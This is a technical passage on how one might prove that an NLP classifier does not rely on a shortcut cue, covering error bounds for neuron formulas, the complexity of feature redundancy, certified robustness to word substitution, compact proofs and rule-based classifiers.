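Some natural cues are no harder to find than planted ones. Word overlap, for example, affects many sentence pairs, so a search that includes it as a feature should find it more easily than a rare token. Researchers can also avoid artificial phrases by selecting training examples in which a natural cue and a label occur together, as Bolaños and colleagues did with sounds. They can also test a method on shortcuts that other methods have already confirmed, but this favors shortcuts that are easy to find.

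Reporting separate detection rates for strong and weak cues is better than reporting a single average. Suppose 10% of classifiers have a strong shortcut, which the method finds 95% of the time, and another 20% have a weak one, which it finds 30% of the time. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, a classifier in which the method finds nothing still has a 19% chance of having a shortcut, almost always a weak one. Someone who tested the method only on strong planted cues, and applied the 95% detection rate to all shortcuts, would put that chance at 2%.

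## What a proof of absence would require

Planting shortcuts can show how often a search misses one, but if the detection rate is below 100%, finding no shortcut does not prove that there is none. A proof has to cover every input in a stated set. Formulas for hidden units could be part of such a proof, but they would have to predict how strongly each unit fires, not just whether it fires.

### How closely the formulas would have to fit

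Neither Mu and Andreas nor later work on formulas seems to state when a set of formulas would certify that a classifier does not use a shortcut. For a classifier like the one Mu and Andreas studied, three lines of algebra give a sufficient condition.

Let h_j(x) be the activation of unit j on input x, and let w_j be the difference between the unit's weights for two labels, such as contradiction and entailment. The difference between the two scores, D(x), is a constant plus the sum of w_j h_j(x) over all units. Now suppose that two things hold for every allowed input x and its edited version x′:

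- Each activation h_j stays within a distance e_j of g_j, which has one value when the unit's formula is true and another when it is false.
- The edit does not change the truth value of any formula, so g_j(x′) = g_j(x).

Then:

1. D(x′) − D(x) = Σ w_j (h_j(x′) − h_j(x))
2. |h_j(x′) − h_j(x)| ≤ |h_j(x′) − g_j(x′)| + |g_j(x) − h_j(x)| ≤ 2e_j
3. |D(x′) − D(x)| ≤ 2 Σ |w_j| e_j

If the predicted label leads every other label by more than this bound, the edit cannot change the prediction.

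The bound is very demanding. With 1,024 units, an average |w_j| of 0.1 and an error e_j of 0.5 for every unit, it is 2 × 1,024 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 102. A lead of 3 already means odds of 20 to 1 between the two labels, but certifying a prediction with that lead would require errors below about 0.015. The assumed average of 0.1 is realistic, since the contradiction and entailment weights of units 15, 39, 99, 133, 473 and 870 differ by 0.13 on average.

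The activations in the NLI study reach about 30, and the formulas do not come close to predicting them within 0.015. Unit 870's formula is false for the pair about a "guy" and a giant blackberry, where the unit's activation is 29.3, and also for many pairs where its activation is 0. Since g_j has the same value for all these pairs, the best choice is halfway between 0 and 29.3, which leaves an error of at least 14.7. This is almost a thousand times too large, and unit 870 alone adds 2.5 to the bound.

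Fitting a separate formula to each range of activations would reduce the error, but not enough. Five equal ranges between 0 and 30 would leave an error of 3, which is 200 times the required 0.015. Reaching 0.015 would take about a thousand ranges per unit.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every unit has its largest possible error at the same time and that all the errors push in the same direction. In practice, many would cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this without showing it. It also has to count rarely active units in full, unless it shows that they stay off on all allowed inputs.

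The second condition can fail even if no formula mentions the cue. With the premise "The hall is empty", changing the hypothesis from "Nobody is in the hall" to "The hall is deserted" raises the overlap from 50% to 60%, by Mu and Andreas's definition. Any formula that depends on whether the overlap exceeds 50% can then change truth value. The bound can still cover such units if we add |w_j| times the difference between the two values of g_j, but this makes it even larger.

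The hardest part would be to prove the error bounds e_j. Each has to hold for every allowed input, so the proof would have to derive it from the network's weights rather than from measurements on 10,000 pairs. Someone who could do that might be able to bound the change h_j(x′) − h_j(x) directly, without a formula. Formulas are useful for a certificate only if they make this derivation easier.

### Deciding whether a feature can ever matter

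A feature is globally redundant if changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other features. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study how hard it is to decide this for different kinds of classifier with yes-or-no features and two labels. They mention gender and age as features that a classifier should not use.

| Classifier | Complexity of deciding global redundancy |
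|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time |
| Linear model | coNP-complete |
| Neural network with hidden layers | coNP-complete |

For a coNP-complete problem like this one, a negative answer always has a short proof. Here, the proof is two inputs that differ only in the feature and get different labels. No known form of proof is always short when the answer is positive. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows at most as a fixed power of the classifier's size.

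A decision tree checks one feature at a time and assigns a label at the end of each path. To test whether a feature is redundant, the algorithm takes every pair of paths that end in different labels and checks whether two inputs could follow them while differing only in that feature. The feature matters if this is possible for any pair, and is redundant otherwise. A tree with 1,000 endpoints has about 500,000 pairs of paths, which a computer can check quickly. The result in the table also covers a more general class of decision diagrams, in which paths can merge.

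Bassan and colleagues show that linear models are a hard case too, even though anyone can read their weights. They use the subset-sum problem, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some of a given set of positive whole numbers add up to a target T. They turn each number into the weight of a feature, give the suspect feature a weight of 1/2, and subtract T + 1/4 from the total. The model predicts the first label if the result is positive.

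For the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 12, the model subtracts 12.25. If the features with weights 3 and 9 are present, the score is −0.25 without the suspicious feature and +0.25 with it, so the feature changes the label. For a target of 11, the model subtracts 11.25. No subset of the numbers adds up to 11, and the nearest totals, 9 and 12, give scores of −2.25 and +0.75. Adding the suspicious feature's weight of 1/2 never changes the sign, so the feature is redundant even though its weight is nonzero. In general, the suspicious feature is redundant exactly when no subset adds up to the target, so a fast test for redundancy would also solve the subset-sum problem quickly.

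This hardness applies to changes in the predicted label. If reliance also includes changes in probability, a linear model is easy to check, because any feature with a nonzero weight always changes the score. In a network with hidden layers, the weights do not show as directly whether a feature affects the score.

Deciding whether a feature is redundant can be even harder for a single prediction than for the whole classifier. A feature is redundant for one input if it belongs to no minimal set of features that fixes the prediction. A single prediction can have exponentially many such sets, but the classifier as a whole has exactly one minimal set that fixes all its predictions, and every feature outside it is globally redundant. As a result, for decision trees, the question is coNP-complete for one prediction but takes polynomial time for the whole classifier.

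### What hardness leaves possible

If P ≠ NP, the result rules out a fast method that gives the right answer for every network. It doesn't rule out a fast proof for a particular network, or a method that sometimes answers "unknown". Developers can also train a classifier to be easier to analyze.

The linear case is often easy in practice. Suppose a model has 2,000 word features, its weights are multiples of 0.001, and their absolute values add up to at most 100. The features can produce at most 100,001 different totals. A program can list the possible totals by adding one word at a time, which takes about 200 million simple steps. The problem is hard when the weights have so many digits that the list becomes too long.

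The theorem also allows every combination of features, including combinations that never occur in real text. If a word changes the label only when the text also contains fifty unrelated words, it is not redundant, but it may still be harmless. A proof of redundancy is therefore stronger than most users need. Restricting the combinations to plausible text would make the claim more relevant, but it would require a definition of plausible text precise enough for a proof.

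*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) surveys methods that prove formulas about a network's predictions. It defines a space explanation as a formula that guarantees the network will give a particular label to every input that satisfies it. To check one, a program translates the network into logical constraints, then adds the formula and the condition that the network gives a different label. If a solver proves that no input satisfies all of these constraints, the guarantee holds.

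One of their examples is a network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden units:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The network predicts the first label if h₁ is at least 4h₂. The formula x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 guarantees this label. Since x₂ is at most 4, the second hidden unit is off whenever the formula is true, and x₂ then has no effect on the prediction.

This is a small certificate of absence, but it is conditional, because raising x₂ from 0 to 4 changes the label when x₁ and x₃ are both 0. Mu and Andreas's formulas look similar, but they summarize a unit's behavior on a sample, while the solver's result covers every point of the input space.

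Kolárik and colleagues describe networks with a fixed list of numerical inputs. In the NLI classifier, the layers after the two sentence readers fit this description, since they take 2,048 numbers as input. Even with a proof about those layers, we would still need to show how editing a cue can change these numbers.

### Certified robustness to word substitution

For text, the most developed proofs concern word substitutions. The researcher chooses a text and a list of permitted replacements for each word, then tries to prove that no combination of replacements changes the classifier's label. A sentence of 20 words with eight alternatives per word has 9^20 versions, or about 10^19, which is too many to test one by one.

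Robin Jia and colleagues addressed this problem in 2019 with interval bound propagation. The method finds the lowest and highest value that each number in a word's vector can have under the permitted replacements. It then calculates the possible range of every value in the next layer, and so on up to the label scores. For example, if a lies between 1 and 1.2 and b between 0.5 and 0.9, then 2a − b lies between 1.1 and 1.9. The method certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score of the predicted label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

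These ranges can be much too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. If a lies between 1 and 2, a − a is always zero, but treating the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. The bound for formulas has the same weakness, since it allows every unit to have its worst error at once.

Newer methods limit how fast the output can change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses a matrix M of limits on the slope, or how much each output can change per unit of change in each input. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits T on the curvature, or how fast the slope itself can change. If a substitution changes input number j by δ_j, output i changes by at most

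Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j,k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

During training, the method penalizes large values of M and T. On a Yahoo dataset, Bouri and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 90.7%, about 23.4% above that of the method that limits only the slope. Certified accuracy usually means the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labeling correctly under all permitted substitutions.

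The improvement more likely comes from training, which makes the classifier smoother, than from the curvature term, which probably does not make the proof tighter. By the paper's definition, M bounds the slope everywhere in the input range. If that range has no gaps, the first sum is already a valid bound, and adding the second can only increase it.

Bouri and colleagues derive their limits for LSTMs and convolutional networks, but not for transformers. A similar certificate therefore seems feasible for Mu and Andreas's recurrent classifier, though the classifier would probably need retraining.

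A certificate that covers synonym swaps does not show that a classifier ignores a cue. *S-GBT* allows a word to be replaced only by its nearest neighbors in a space of word vectors. As with the edited film reviews, a guarantee for swapping "terrible" with "dreadful" would not cover reliance on negative words in general. A word-by-word list of replacements also does not cover rewriting "Nobody is in the hall" as "The hall is deserted", which changes several words and their order. Bouri and colleagues describe an earlier method that handles predefined changes to the text more generally, but it becomes less effective as the number of permitted substitutions grows.

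The approach fits irrelevant cues much better. Eshuijs and colleagues, for example, planted actor names in film reviews. A researcher could allow each name in a review to change into any other name on a list and keep all other words fixed. Proving that the label stays the same would establish the absence claim for that review and list. Bouri and colleagues criticize many certified defenses for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. That assumption is not a problem here, because the researcher decides which edits the claim covers.

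Such proofs are still local because each starts from a particular text. If the method certifies 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen reviews, it proves the claim for those 900 and supports an estimate for similar reviews. The other 100 remain undecided, since failing to find a proof does not show that the classifier relies on the names.

Randomized smoothing can handle larger models because it needs only their predictions. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to language models. The method makes many random variants of a text by masking some words and replacing them with similar ones, classifies each variant, and returns the most common label. Its guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original model.

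Suppose a simpler version of smoothing only masks words, each with a probability of 80%. The word "nobody" then survives in 20% of the variants, so replacing it can change at most 20% of the votes. If the most common label leads by more than 40 percentage points, the smoothed prediction cannot change. But the original model could still answer "contradiction" every time it sees the word. The certificate is therefore useful only if the developer deploys the smoothed classifier.

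### Proofs built on an explanation

A good explanation of a network can make a proof much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no ordinary hidden layer. On average, the models were correct on 99.92% of all inputs.

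The researchers found that the head attends much more to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to most. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. They used this explanation to write programs that read a model's weights and calculate an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. They separately proved that each program's result is valid for any model of this type.

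| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement of the estimate | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because the largest number, the last number and one other number are enough to describe the worst case. The shorter proofs rely more on the explanation, which is not exact, so they have to allow for larger errors, and some of the shortest prove almost nothing.

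The loss comes from the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. An ordinary experiment might set such a part to zero and measure the effect. When Gross and colleagues did this with the part of the attention score that depends on a number's position, average accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. A proof has to assume instead that the part takes whatever values would lower accuracy the most.

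If several parts contain such unexplained noise, their worst-case effects add up or multiply, even when the actual effect is tiny. Gross and colleagues call this the main obstacle to short proofs. The bound of 102 for the NLI classifier has the same cause, and it covers only the final layer.

Even a proven accuracy of 95.3% would not show that a model does not use a shortcut. On this task, it leaves roughly 800,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs without a guarantee, and in a text classifier, those inputs could include every sentence with the cue. A proof of absence would have to cover all inputs with the cue and show that the output stays the same after the edit.

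The absence of a shortcut would in one respect be easier to specify than accuracy, because it does not require a formal definition of the correct label. Nobody has such a definition for whether one English sentence entails another. An absence claim needs only an exact description of the permitted inputs and edits, although someone still has to make sure that the edits preserve the true label.

Boolean formulas could serve as the explanation in such a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations from any method that describes a network's mechanism. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance. With formulas as loose as those for the NLI classifier, the guarantee would almost certainly be worthless, but attempting the proof would measure how far the formulas fall short of what it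 needs.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets a more achievable standard. It examines a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. Each formula combines ten conditions of the form "A or B", using up to five variables, which may be negated. This is the 2-SAT problem, and the model answers 99.76% of the test cases correctly.

The paper proposes four axioms for judging an explanation that breaks the network's computation into steps. The first two require the explanation to predict the network's internal values, and the other two require the output to stay the same when the explanation's values replace the network's own. In each pair, one axiom applies to all the steps up to a given point together, and the other applies to each step separately.

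Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a given distribution, which the researchers check on a sample. The result is therefore a statistical claim about typical inputs, not a guarantee for every input. A rare cue could still cause errors on the remaining inputs, which make up at most a fraction ε of the distribution.

These axioms would still be a useful test for formulas. Mu and Andreas checked how well each formula describes its unit, which roughly corresponds to predicting internal values. They did not report what happens when the formulas replace the units. One could set all 1,024 activations to the values their formulas predict and compare the new labels with the original ones. If many labels changed, the formulas would miss information the classifier uses. If almost none changed, one could repeat the test on pairs that contain the cue.

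### Classifiers made of rules

A classifier can also consist of rules from the start, which removes the gap between the explanation and the model. *Pruning Literals for Highly Efficient Explainability at Word Level* (Yadav, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) describes how one such classifier, the Tsetlin machine, works on text. Each rule, or clause, lists words that must occur and words that must not, and it is true only when all of these conditions hold. Half of the clauses for a label vote for it when they are true, and the other half vote against it. The classifier chooses the label with the highest total.

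If a word appears in no clause, either as required or as forbidden, adding or removing it cannot change any vote. The word is then globally redundant, and searching the clauses proves this for every possible text. There are no errors e_j to bound, because the formulas are the classifier. Another word that tends to appear with the cue may still carry some of its information.

The reverse does not hold, because a word may appear in a clause without ever changing the winning label, for example if the other votes always outweigh that clause. Checking for this requires analyzing how the clauses interact.

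In practice, many words may appear in some clause. The clauses tend to be very long, and most of their conditions exclude words. Training starts from random settings, and conditions that have little effect on the predictions can remain in the clauses, such as NOT "here" and NOT "ever" in an example about restaurant reviews.

Yadav and colleagues therefore remove the conditions that occur least often across the clauses, in steps from 5% to 50%. They report that this does not reduce accuracy much and raises it by 4% to 9% on some test data. If the pruning removes both forms of a word, the shortened machine provably does not use it. But if a developer prunes the clauses only for display and continues to use the original machine, the removed words may still affect its predictions.

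The machine's input records only which words occur, so its output also provably cannot depend on their order or on how often each one occurs. This certificate is not always desirable, because a simple design can rule out reasoning that the task needs along with a shortcut. Like a formula over word features, such a classifier cannot distinguish who visited whom in the example with the doctors and the lawyer.

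Logic Explained Networks do not offer the same guarantee, although they look similar. They are neural networks that also return logical formulas over their input words, and they can classify text themselves or explain another classifier. *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) used them to assign tags such as "Python" or "C#" to programming questions.

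The network calculates an importance score for each word from the weights that connect that word to the first layer. Only words with a score of at least 0.5 can enter a formula. The formula for a single prediction joins the important words, or their absence, with AND. To describe a whole label, the method joins some of the most common single-prediction formulas with OR, choosing the combination that works best on validation data.

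A word can therefore fall below the threshold, or appear only in a formula that the method drops, and still affect the prediction. A proof that the network ignores a word would require all the weights from that word to the first layer to be exactly zero. Training encourages the network to concentrate on few words, but a word with a low importance score can still have nonzero weights.

Jain and colleagues also give an example of a misleading formula. For a question about a .NET collection, the original method explained the tag "C#" with the formula ".NET AND NOT C#", although the absence of "C#" did not favor the tag. Their improved version flips each condition and drops it if the flip makes the predicted tag more likely. In the example, it returns just ".NET".

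They then planted misleading features in the training data and checked in 20 runs per setting whether the formulas revealed them. The improved version succeeded in 80% of runs in one setting and 95% in another with a stronger bias, compared with 10% and 55% for the original. Because even the improved version missed the planted features in some runs, a feature's absence from the formulas is only evidence that the classifier does not use it, whereas absence from all clauses of a Tsetlin machine is proof.

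For some cues, a developer can get a certificate without using an interpretable classifier. If a program replaces every actor's name on a list with the same placeholder before the review reaches the network, two reviews that differ only in those names become identical inputs and must get the same prediction, whatever the network has learned. This works only for names that the program recognizes, and the rest of the review may still reveal who the actor is. The method is also unsuitable for cues that the task needs. Replacing both "not" and "now" with the same placeholder would prevent the classifier from relying on negation, but would also prevent it from distinguishing "The shop is now open" from "The shop is not open".
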